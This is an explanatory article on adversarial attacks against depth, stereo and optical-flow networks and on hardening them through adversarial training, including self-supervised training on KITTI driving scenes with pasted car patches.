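# Adversarial training for depth and optical-flow networks

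## What do depth and flow networks estimate, and how are they fooled?

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool by training it to produce the right output on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to raise its error. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Depth networks instead estimate how far away each pixel is, and optical-flow networks estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Both work with ordinary cameras, which makes them attractive for self-driving cars and robots, but their estimates can be badly wrong when someone changes the image slightly or places a printed pattern in the scene.

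### Three tasks at one pixel

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the surface seen at each pixel of a single colour image. For a pixel on the back of a car 14 metres ahead, the correct output is 14 metres. The image alone does not determine this distance, because a small nearby object and a large distant one can look the same. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) calls the task ill-posed for this reason. A network relies on what it has learned from many other scenes to estimate the distance.

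Stereo estimation uses two cameras side by side. The output at a pixel is the disparity, the number of pixels a scene point shifts between the left and right images. Depth equals focal length times camera spacing, divided by disparity. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz et al.) gives a spacing of 54 centimetres for the car that recorded KITTI, the driving dataset behind most results on these attacks. With a focal length of, say, 700 pixels, a disparity of 21 pixels means a distance of 18 metres, and 7 pixels means 54 metres. If each disparity is lowered by one pixel, the estimated distance increases by 0.9 metres for the near point and 9 metres for the far one.

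An optical-flow network compares two successive frames and outputs a pair of numbers (u, v) for each pixel. A value of (12, −3) means that whatever the pixel showed has moved 12 pixels to the right and 3 up, since image rows are numbered from top to bottom. Camera motion and object motion both contribute to the flow. A flow network has to search a much larger area for each match than a stereo network does, because in stereo a point can only shift along its own row.

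### Why many depth networks never see measured depth

The obvious way to train a depth network is to pair images with measured distances. For outdoor scenes, these usually come from lidar, a scanner that times laser pulses. Lidar is costly, and its measurements have gaps. The scanner on the KITTI car collected about 120,000 points per turn, according to Geiger and colleagues, spread over the full circle around the car. One camera image held about half a million pixels and covered roughly a quarter of that circle, so about one pixel in sixteen had a measurement. *Towards Zero-Shot Scale-Aware Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) also lists noisy data and the need for dedicated, calibrated hardware as drawbacks.

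Video and stereo pairs are plentiful by comparison, and many depth networks learn from those alone. The training procedure uses the estimated depth to rebuild one view of a scene from another, then corrects the network where the rebuilt view differs from the real one. Monodepth2, introduced by Godard and colleagues and a common target for later attacks, learns this way from stereo pairs, video or both. Learning without known depths makes these networks difficult to harden, since standard adversarial training needs the correct depth for every training image.

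### KITTI and the error measures

KITTI went online in March 2012. Geiger and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, fitted a station wagon with colour and greyscale cameras, a laser scanner and a GPS system, and drove it around Karlsruhe, in the countryside and on highways. They made the raw recordings on five days in September and October 2011, all in daylight, and left night, fog and rain for later. Robustness figures on KITTI therefore cover only daytime driving in one German region.

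KITTI's *Optical Flow Evaluation* page describes two benchmarks. The 2012 version has 194 training and 195 test scenes, all with static surroundings, and the 2015 version has 200 of each and adds moving objects. The 2015 benchmark counts a pixel as correct if its error is under 3 pixels or under 5 per cent. For single-image depth, many papers use the "Eigen split", a standard division of the KITTI recordings into training and test images.

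Two measures of accuracy come up repeatedly for depth networks. ABSE is the mean absolute depth error, and δ is the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference. Suppose three pixels are 10, 20 and 40 metres away and a network estimates 11, 18 and 52. The errors are 1, 2 and 12 metres, so the ABSE is 5 metres. The estimates are off by factors of 1.10, 1.11 and 1.30, so two of the three pixels are within the limit and δ is 0.67. The distant pixel accounts for most of the ABSE, but δ would still be 0.67 if the network had estimated 400 metres for it. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, measured an ABSE of 2.1 metres and a δ of 0.88 for Monodepth2 on unaltered KITTI images. The best network trained on measured depth in Godard and colleagues' comparison reached a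 δ of 0.93.

Flow papers mostly report the end-point error (EPE), which is the length of the difference between the estimated and true motion vectors, averaged over pixels. Suppose the true vectors at three pixels are (10, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 0), and the estimates are (9, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 3). The differences have lengths 1, 5 and 3, so the EPE is 3 pixels.

When the input has been attacked, the right reference for the estimate is less obvious. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, measure the distance between the attacked flow and the network's own flow on the original frames. They argue that the true flow of altered frames is generally unknown, and that accuracy and robustness should be measured separately. Other papers compare the attacked flow with the ground truth, so two EPE figures for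 similar attacks may not measure the same thing.

### How large a change the attacker may make

An attack adds a perturbation to the image, and the perturbation must be limited because an unlimited one could black out the whole picture. Researchers write the limit as ε and measure the perturbation in one of three ways. An L∞ bound limits the change to any one pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 lets each value change by about 5 of the 255 steps in an eight-bit image. An L2 bound limits the overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An L0 bound limits how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes. Cheng and colleagues express the L0 bound as a fraction of the image, so ε = 1/10 allows changes to a tenth of the pixels.

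The L∞, L2 and L0 norms can rank perturbations very differently. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 values in a greyscale image gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.01, an L2 size of 1 and an L0 size of 10,000. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation whose size is 1 in all three norms.

A patch is an image region of limited area in which the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. An attacker can print a patch and place it in a scene. Cheng and colleagues explain that physical attacks often need large pixel changes because the pattern has to keep working despite camera noise and changes in light, viewing angle and distance.

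### Computing the attack

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make matters worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every value by the full ε in that direction, in one step:

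$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y the correct output, θ the network's weights and L the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues trace the effect to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. If a unit sums 100,000 inputs with weights of average size 0.01, shifting each input by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the sum by 0.01 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

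In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) tested stereo networks on 40 validation pairs from KITTI 2015. Random noise of up to 0.02 hardly changed the error, but one FGSM step of that size raised the share of wrong pixels from 3.3 to 97.3 per cent for PSMNet, and from 1.3 to 42.1 per cent for AANet, which matches features of the two images explicitly. Even ε = 0.002, about half an intensity level in an eight-bit image, raised PSMNet's share to 38 per cent. This is more surprising than it would be for single-image depth, because two images determine the distance to a textured surface by geometry alone when both cameras see it. Stronger versions of the attack corrupted the estimates on such surfaces too.

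The stronger versions repeat the step. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a small amount along its sign, clips any value that is more than ε from the original, and repeats from the new image. Recomputing the gradient helps because the network is only roughly linear, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, often started from a random point within the bound. With 40 steps at ε = 0.02, Wong and colleagues raised PSMNet's error to 100 per cent and AANet's to about 87 per cent.

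Withstanding an attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attack's step size is badly chosen. If the steps add up to exactly ε, the attack reaches the bound only at the end and has no steps left to refine the perturbation there. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out this weakness in common uses of I-FGSM. Cheng and colleagues take 10 steps of a quarter of ε each, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region from any starting point.

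Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and typically builds the perturbation on another network, hoping it will also fool the target. Wong and colleagues found that perturbations built for AANet did great damage to another stereo network, DeepPruner, but those built for DeepPruner did not do the same to AANet. A universal attack uses one perturbation for many images, so the attacker need not compute a new one for each frame.

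Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) published the first adversarial attack on optical-flow networks in *Attacking Optical Flow*. They optimised a small coloured disc to turn the estimated motion as far as possible from the direction the network gave for the clean frames when the disc was pasted into both frames. Because they used the network's own clean output as the reference, they could use about 32,000 unlabelled KITTI frames instead of the 200 annotated examples. They varied the disc's position, angle and size during optimisation so that it would work anywhere in the image.

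A disc 25 pixels across, 0.1 per cent of the image, doubled the EPE of FlowNetC from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and one covering 4.8 per cent raised it to 95.3. The largest disc raised the EPE of PWC-Net, which estimates motion from coarse to fine, only from 11.0 to 12.5. The difference is due to how each architecture gathers information across the image. Ranjan and colleagues then optimised a single disc against PWC-Net and FlowNet2 together. It raised the EPE of FlowNetC, which they had not used to design it, to 86.1 pixels, or 80.7 excluding the pixels under the disc. A printed copy also disrupted FlowNetC in a real scene, with the camera still or moving, but the evidence is video footage without error figures.

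### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of perturbations η that the attacker may use, for instance all those within an L∞ bound of ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program computes a new attack against the current weights with PGD or FGSM, then updates the weights on the altered images.

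Several depth papers from 2018 onwards use "adversarial" to describe training with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones while the depth network learns to fool it. *Generative Adversarial Networks for unsupervised monocular depth prediction* (Aleotti, Tosi and colleagues) does this, and *Unsupervised Adversarial Depth Estimation using Cycled Generative Networks* (2018) follows the same general scheme. *On the Benefit of Adversarial Training for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Groenendijk, Karaoglu and colleagues, 2019) also uses "adversarial training" in this sense. This setup is a min-max game too, but nobody attacks the input, and the goal is more accurate depth on ordinary images.

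The first results for adversarial training came from classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered images, which cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, and their classifier was 46 per cent accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that PGD comes close to the worst case any gradient-based attack can find.

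If the inner maximum is computed exactly and the resulting loss is small, no perturbation in S can do much harm. PGD only approximates that maximum, and the evidence that the approximation is good comes from classifiers of small images. The guarantee also covers only perturbations in S, so training a network against faint L∞ noise does not guarantee that it will withstand a printed disc.

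## What changes when the network outputs a number at every pixel?

An attack on a classifier succeeds once the predicted class is wrong, and the attacker gains little by pushing further. Errors in depth and flow estimates vary in size. For a car 14 metres away, an estimate of 15 metres is slightly wrong, 30 is worse and 400 is worse still. The min-max formula still applies, but its user has to decide which error the attacker should increase, what to compare the estimate with, and whether the correct output is still correct after the image has changed.

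Attack strength also needs a new definition. Against a classifier, an attack is stronger if it changes the label with a smaller perturbation. For optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues fix the size of the perturbation and call an attack stronger if it brings the estimated flow closer to a target flow the attacker chooses.

Some benchmarks restore a threshold between right and wrong estimates. KITTI counts a pixel as wrong if its error is at least 3 pixels and at least 5 per cent of the true value, a rule Wong and colleagues applied to stereo. A true disparity of 20 pixels estimated as 24 counts the same as one estimated as 100, so once every pixel is wrong, the error rate stays at 100 per cent even if the estimates get worse.

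### Which error should the attacker raise?

The obvious losses are the absolute error (L1), the squared error (L2) and, for flow, the end-point error (EPE). The first flow attacks instead used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two motion vectors. If the true motion is (10, 0) and the network estimates (1, 0), the cosine similarity is 1, its maximum, although the estimate is 9 pixels short.

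Schmalfuss and colleagues compared three of these losses on RAFT, a flow network that refines its estimate in repeated steps. They allowed an average change of 0.5 per cent of the colour range and tried to make the network output zero flow everywhere. The resulting estimates were on average 3.5 pixels from that target with the EPE loss, 7.5 with the squared error and 32.4 with the cosine loss. The cosine loss gives no usable gradient when the target is zero, so the perturbation stayed at its starting value. When the target was the reverse of the original flow, the cosine loss still did worse than the EPE loss, at 86.0 pixels against 18.8.

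A target also limits how much damage the attack can do. If the network estimates 12 pixels of motion at some point in the clean image, an attack that reaches a target of zero motion changes that estimate by 12 pixels, and one that reaches a target of reversed motion changes it by 24.

Attacks on depth networks often push the estimates in one direction. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023, extended in a 2024 paper) try to make an object look farther away than it is, the dangerous error for a car that has to brake. Their attack minimizes the mean of (1/D)², where D is the estimated depth, plus a term that limits the number of altered pixels. Because it uses inverse depth, the depth loss can't fall below zero and is most sensitive to near pixels. Pushing an estimate from 5 to 10 metres lowers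 (1/D)² by 0.03, while pushing one from 50 to 100 metres lowers it by only 0.0003.

### Measured truth or the network's own output?

An attack's effect on a depth estimate should be measured against the clean estimate to find how far the output can be pushed, and against the true distance to find how wrong it can get. Suppose a car is 20 metres away and the network estimates 22 on the clean image. An attack that moves the estimate to 18 changes it by 4 metres, but the error is 2 metres both before and after. An attack that moves the estimate to 20 removes the error entirely.

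Wong and colleagues used measured disparity as the reference when attacking stereo networks. On KITTI, this excludes pixels without a lidar measurement, which make up most of the image. The network's own clean output covers every pixel and requires no measurements, but it has two drawbacks.

If an attack maximizes the squared difference between the network's outputs on the attacked and clean images, its gradient is zero at the unaltered image, because the two outputs are identical there. A one-step attack such as FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. PGD avoids the problem if it starts from a random point within the bound, and using a fixed target such as zero flow also avoids it.

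The other drawback matters more in training. A network that outputs 15 metres for every pixel of every image is perfectly stable but useless. Cheng and colleagues warn that adversarial training without true depth may produce robust but incorrect estimates. Comparing with the clean output therefore works as a training signal only if something else keeps the clean output accurate.

### One output, solved by hand

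For most networks, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Linear regression is an exception, so we can use it to see what adversarial training does to a model that outputs a number.

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Its residual on a clean example is r = y − w·x. A perturbation η changes the residual to r − w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, then w·η can be at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) in size, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that the prediction moves away from y. The worst squared error is therefore

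$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(y - w\cdot(x+\eta)\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big)^2$$

A linear model with weights w = (2, −1) predicts 1 for the input x = (1, 1). If the target is y = 1.5, the residual is 0.5 and the squared loss is 0.25. The weights have an L1 norm of 3, so an attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.1 can raise the loss to at most (0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.64. The attacker does this by lowering the first input to 0.9 and raising the second to 1.1, which reduces the prediction to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and increases the residual to 0.8. A single FGSM step finds this perturbation, provided the clean residual is not zero.

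*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that each way of bounding the perturbation has a matching way of measuring the weights. An L2 bound matches the L2 norm of the weights, so the same example with an L2 limit of 0.1 has a worst loss of about 0.52. The rule also holds for absolute error, where the example's worst loss is 0.8. So with a single output, the choice between L1 and L2 error doesn't change the best perturbation.

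In their result for classifiers, the attack lowers the margin, the amount by which the model favours the correct label, by ε‖w‖₁. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin exceeds 1, an example with a margin of 2 still has zero loss after the attack lowers it to 1.7. In regression, even an example that the model fits perfectly has a worst-case loss of (ε‖w‖₁)², or 0.09 with the weights above. Because regression has no decision boundary, every training example pushes for smaller weights, however well the model already fits it.

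### What the penalty does to the weights

In the example, the weights (0.75, 0.75) predict 1.5 exactly and have an L1 norm of only 1.5. At ε = 0.1, their worst loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and no other weights do better. They remain the best until ε reaches 1. Above that, the best weights are zero, and the model outputs 0 for every input.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. When a model has more weights than training examples and ε is below a threshold, adversarial training finds the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. When ε is large enough, it sets every weight to zero. For values of ε in between, training against L∞ perturbations behaves much like the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the two methods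 gave almost indistinguishable weights. Training against L2 perturbations behaves like ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights but rarely sets any to zero.

Sparse weights help if only a few inputs matter. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) proves that under this condition L∞ training reaches the best error rate any method can guarantee. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) adds that such training recovers the zero weights only if ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A statistician can tune ε this way, but a defender has to prepare for the attacker's ε, which doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

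There is a price on clean data, which Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out for L2 attacks and normally distributed inputs. If R is the mean squared error on clean inputs, the mean worst-case error is

$$R_{adv} = R + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{R} + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

which is the average of (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² over the residuals. The weights with the best trade-off between the two errors are the true weights, all scaled down by the same factor. Take one input with variance 1, a true weight of 1, noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.5. The weight that minimizes the worst-case error is about 0.52. It lowers that error from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the clean error from 1.00 to 1.23. Unlimited data would not remove this loss, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the true weight.

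Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training lowers the clean error when there are fewer examples than weights, and raises it when examples are plentiful. Depth networks have millions of weights and strongly correlated inputs, so we can't use either result to predict how adversarial training will affect their clean error.

The formula holds approximately for deep networks, because a network is nearly linear around each image when ε is small enough. The gradient of one output with respect to the image takes the place of w. Adversarial training then penalizes the total sensitivity of each pixel's estimate to all the image values that can influence it.

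### Many outputs share one perturbation

When a network predicts a depth map or flow field, a single perturbation affects hundreds of thousands of outputs, and the change that increases the error most at one pixel may reduce it at another. The attacker's loss is usually an average over pixels, so how that average is computed determines which pixels the attack targets.

Suppose the depth estimates at two pixels are too large by 0.5 and 4 metres, and that an error above 1 metre counts as wrong. The attacker can shift both estimates by up to 1 metre, but only in opposite directions. Raising the first and lowering the second gives errors of 1.5 and 3 metres, so both pixels are wrong, but the mean squared error falls from 8.1 to 5.6. Lowering the first and raising the second gives errors of −0.5 and 5 metres and increases the mean squared error to 12.6. An attacker who maximizes squared error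 will therefore make the second pixel's error larger and leave the first pixel correct.

This happens because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error. At the start, the second pixel's gradient is eight times as large as the first's. With absolute error, the two gradients are equal in size and here cancel out, so the first gradient step does nothing.

Whether that attack is wasteful depends on the purpose. In segmentation, where a network assigns a class to each pixel, a wrong pixel can't become more wrong, and any effort spent on it is lost. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observed that wrong pixels nonetheless dominate the averaged loss during an attack. Their method splits the loss into two sums and changes the weights as the attack proceeds:

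$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

N is the number of pixels, t is the current step and T is the number of steps. In a ten-step attack, correctly classified pixels have weight 1 and misclassified pixels have weight 0 at the first step. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25 at the sixth step, and 0.55 and 0.45 at the tenth. Gu and colleagues increase λ from zero because pixels that the attack ignores can become correctly classified again.

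Adversarial training can also use the SegPGD attack. Accuracy is measured here by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area they cover together, then averages over classes. On the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes, the segmentation network PSPNet had an mIoU of 4.0 per cent under a 100-step attack after three-step PGD training, and 13.0 per cent after three-step SegPGD training. With seven training steps, the scores were 22.8 and 23.1 per cent, so most of SegPGD's benefit on this dataset came from making a short attack more effective.

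SegPGD separates correctly classified pixels from incorrect ones, but a regression network's outputs don't divide that way. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the split with a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the network's output at a pixel and the reference after a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In a two-class segmentation problem, a pixel with 90 per cent probability on the correct class has a weight of 0.99, and one with 10 per cent has a weight of 0.11. In a targeted attack, the weight is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so pixels far from the target count most.

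On RAFT with KITTI 2015 images and a zero-flow target, 40 steps of CosPGD left the estimates an average of 4.8 pixels from the target, compared with 7.3 for PGD. After three steps, the two attacks were almost equal. Without a target, both attacks produced about the same mean end-point error (EPE), but CosPGD left a smaller share of pixels above KITTI's error threshold. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that CosPGD spreads moderate errors over more pixels while PGD concentrates large ones. But if the mean error is the same, fewer pixels above the threshold could equally mean that CosPGD's error is more concentrated.

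The softmax also fits flow and depth poorly. It depends only on the differences between its inputs, so it turns flows of (20, 20) and (0, 0) into the same pair, (0.5, 0.5). An estimate 28 pixels from the zero target therefore gets no weight. If a network outputs one depth value per pixel, the softmax of that single number is always 1. Untargeted CosPGD then reduces to PGD, and the targeted version gives every pixel a weight of zero. CosPGD would need a different weighting function for such a network.

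Agnihotri and colleagues tested CosPGD for adversarial training, but on segmentation. They trained UNet and DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, using three attack steps and an L∞ bound of 8/255. The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, after a 100-step CosPGD attack.

| Attack used in training | UNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 6.29 | 13.07 |
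| SegPGD | 7.28 | 12.78 |
| CosPGD | 30.55 | 13.05 |

The gain for UNet is large, and it is the same size when the test attack is PGD. For DeepLabV3, the choice of training attack made hardly any difference. Two networks with such different results are weak evidence that balancing the pixels improves training in general, and neither network estimates depth or flow. The perturbation bound may be part of the difficulty. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that attacks 76 segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, found that perturbations of 8/255 make almost all of them fail completely.

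### Does the right answer stay the same?

Adversarial training reuses the original answer y for the altered image. This is safe for faint noise on the input to a depth network, because changing each pixel value by 2 per cent does not change the distance to a car in the scene, and a person would still give the same distance.

Flow is less simple, because optical flow is the apparent motion of the image content, and a perturbation is itself image content. If an attacker adds the same pattern to both frames, the pattern doesn't move. When the pattern is faint, zero flow is clearly not the true motion, but as the pattern gets stronger, zero flow becomes a reasonable description of what the frames show. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested perturbations that each had to work on many frame pairs. On all five networks they tried, using the same pattern in both frames brought the predicted flow slightly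 closer to the attack's target of zero than using two different patterns. They suggest that the static structure may be the reason.

A pasted patch is a new object with its own depth and motion. If it sits at the same place in both frames, its true flow is zero, however the scene behind it moves. Ranjan and colleagues scored their discs against zero flow. Scoring against the original ground truth would penalize a correct estimate. For example, if the scene behind the patch moved by 12 pixels and the patch covered 4.8 per cent of the image, a perfect estimate would have an EPE of nearly 0.6 pixels.

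Correcting the ground-truth flow at a pasted patch can lower the measured error. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) pasted a striped disc into KITTI 2015 frames at many positions. With the largest disc, at the median position, RAFT's EPE fell from 5.9 pixels without a patch to 5.2, and PWC-Net's fell from 12.6 to 11.4, probably because the disc hid pixels with difficult motion behind an easy patch of zero flow. A small rise in EPE under a patch attack can therefore mask real damage elsewhere in the image. Schrodi and colleagues also moved, turned and resized the patch between frames, in which case the true flow at the patch follows from the transformation.

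The correct depth for a patch depends on where the patch is supposed to be in the scene. A sticker on the back of a car 14 metres away has a depth of 14 metres, while the same print on a board 6 metres away has a depth of 6 metres and hides whatever is behind it. A patch pasted at a random place in the image, without regard to perspective, may not match any possible scene, in which case it has no true depth.

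Cheng and colleagues avoid this by simulating a flat board of known size at a distance z_c and an angle α to the camera. A point on the board at a horizontal offset s from its centre has depth z_c + s·sin α. For a board 1.8 metres wide, 10 metres away and turned by 30 degrees, the depth ranges from 9.55 metres at one edge to 10.45 at the other. This method doesn't need lidar, and they argue that a flat board is realistic because attackers usually stick patches on flat surfaces.

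A single image may not contain enough information to determine depth, even when the correct depth is well defined. A large, sharp poster of an empty road can look exactly like an empty road from one camera position. The correct depth for the poster is the distance to its surface, but no training can teach a network to tell the two scenes apart from identical images.

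## How can a depth network be hardened without measured depth?

Monodepth2 and similar networks have no measured depth for correcting their output after an attack, and training them only to match their own clean output can make their estimates stable but wrong. Cheng and colleagues instead reuse the signal that originally taught the network depth, the error in rebuilding one camera's view from another's using the estimated depth. If an attack makes a car look farther away than it is, the car appears in the wrong place in the rebuilt view, and this error can be measured without knowing the car's true distance.

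In each training step, the program pastes a flat picture of the back of a car into two neighbouring views of a street, at the positions where two real cameras would have recorded it. In one view, called the target view, it alters some of the car's pixels so that the network overestimates the car's distance. The network estimates a depth map from this altered image, and the program uses the map to rebuild the target view from pixels in the other image, the source view, where the car is unaltered. The program then compares the rebuilt image with the target view as it was before the attack, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

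### Rebuilding one view from another

For each pixel of the target view, the program has to find the place in the source view that shows the same point of the scene. It does this with three equations:

$$P = \hat D(u,v)\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad P' = T_{t\to s}\,P,\qquad \begin{bmatrix}u_s\\v_s\\1\end{bmatrix} = \frac{1}{z'}\,K\,P'$$

Here (u, v) is a pixel in the target view and D̂(u, v) is the depth that the network estimates there from the altered image. The matrix K holds the camera's focal length and image centre. Multiplying the pixel by the inverse of K gives a direction, and multiplying by the depth gives a point P in space, in the target camera's coordinates. The transformation T, a rotation and a shift, converts these into P′, the same point in the source camera's coordinates. K then projects P′ into the source view at (u_s, v_s), where z′ is the depth of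 P′. The rebuilt image takes its colour from that position:

$$I_{s\to t}[u,v] = I_s[u_s, v_s]$$

For two side-by-side cameras a distance b apart, with the source camera on the right, this reduces to u_s = u − f·b/D̂ and v_s = v, where f is the focal length and f·b/D̂ is the disparity.

Godard and colleagues measure the photometric error between two images, at each pixel, as

$$pe(I_a, I_b) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(I_a,I_b)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,|I_a-I_b|, \qquad \alpha = 0.85$$

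The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in a small window around each pixel, and equals 1 when the two windows are identical. Cheng and colleagues keep the SSIM-based error and minimize it between the unaltered target view and the rebuilt one.

The network receives the altered image, but the loss is computed on the original images. Monodepth2, by Godard and colleagues, already handled ordinary colour changes this way, randomly varying the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the network's input but not of the images used in the loss. If the loss compared the rebuilt view with the altered target, it would count the attacker's pattern as an error even at the correct depth, because the source view lacks that pattern.

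### What a wrong depth does to the rebuilt image

For a stereo pair with the 0.54-metre spacing of the KITTI cameras and an assumed focal length of 720 pixels, disparity in pixels is 388.8 divided by the distance in metres, so a car 7 metres away has a disparity of 55.5 pixels. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, an attack on a tenth of a car's pixels changed Monodepth2's distance estimate by an average of 6.08 metres before hardening and 0.25 metres after. The table applies these two errors to the car at 7 metres.

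| Estimated distance (m) | Disparity used to rebuild (pixels) | Displacement of the rebuilt car (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | 55.5 | 0 |
| 13.08 | 29.7 | 25.8 |
| 7.25 | 53.6 | 1.9 |

With the 6.08-metre error, the program reads the source view 25.8 pixels too far to the right for every pixel of the car, so the rebuilt car's details appear the same distance too far to the left. A number plate 52 centimetres wide covers about 53 pixels at this distance, so the rebuilt plate is off by about half its width. The last 26 columns along the car's right edge show the street behind it. With the 0.25-metre error, only thin lines remain around the plate, the lamps and the window.

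The photometric error is largest at these edges. Where the target view shows a white plate with value 0.9 and the rebuilt view shows a dark bumper with value 0.1, the colour term adds 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the SSIM term can add up to 0.85. In the middle of an evenly painted panel, both terms are close to zero whichever disparity the program uses. Godard and colleagues note that the photometric error is ambiguous in areas with little texture. Monodepth2 partly compensates with a smoothness term, which penalizes changes in estimated depth where the image has no edge.

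A large displacement also makes the gradient less reliable. The position (u_s, v_s) usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones. The gradient depends only on those four pixels, so it shows only whether a tiny change in depth would improve the match. If the correct match is 26 pixels away, the gradient may point in the wrong direction. Godard and colleagues reduce this problem by also rebuilding the image from lower-resolution depth maps, where a single depth value moves a whole patch.

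The error signal weakens quickly with distance. Overestimating a car's distance by 1 metre displaces the rebuilt car by 13 pixels if the car is 5 metres away, by 3.5 pixels at 10 metres and by 0.4 pixels at 30 metres. Cheng and colleagues tried six ranges of distance for the pasted car during training. The range of 5 to 10 metres gave the most robust network, even though the tests placed the car up to 30 metres away. They explain that a distant car covers fewer pixels, which leaves less room for the attack and makes the training examples weaker. The shrinking displacement may also have contributed.

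### Pasting a car into two views

Perturbing real objects in front of two real cameras would be slow and expensive, so Cheng and colleagues put a picture of the car on the simulated flat board described earlier. The board has the real width W and height H of the car's rear, and the picture is w by h pixels. The board's centre is at a distance z_c from the target camera, and the board is turned by an angle α. A pixel (u_A, v_A) of the picture then has the position

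$$s = W\Big(\frac{u_A}{w}-\frac12\Big),\qquad x = s\cos\alpha,\qquad y = H\Big(\frac{v_A}{h}-\frac12\Big),\qquad z = z_c + s\sin\alpha$$

where s is the horizontal offset from the centre of the board, and x, y and z are the point's coordinates measured from the target camera. K projects this point into the target view. T and K together project it into the source view. The program copies the picture's colours to both positions and takes every other pixel from a real pair of street images.

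For example, suppose the board is 1.8 metres wide, faces the camera from 7 metres away, and shows a picture 600 pixels wide. A pixel in column 450 is 0.45 metres from the board's centre. It lands 46.3 pixels right of the image centre in the target view and, after subtracting the disparity of 55.5, 9.3 pixels left of the centre in the source view. If the board turns by 30 degrees, the same point moves to a depth of 7.23 metres, and the two positions become 38.8 pixels right and 15.0 pixels left.

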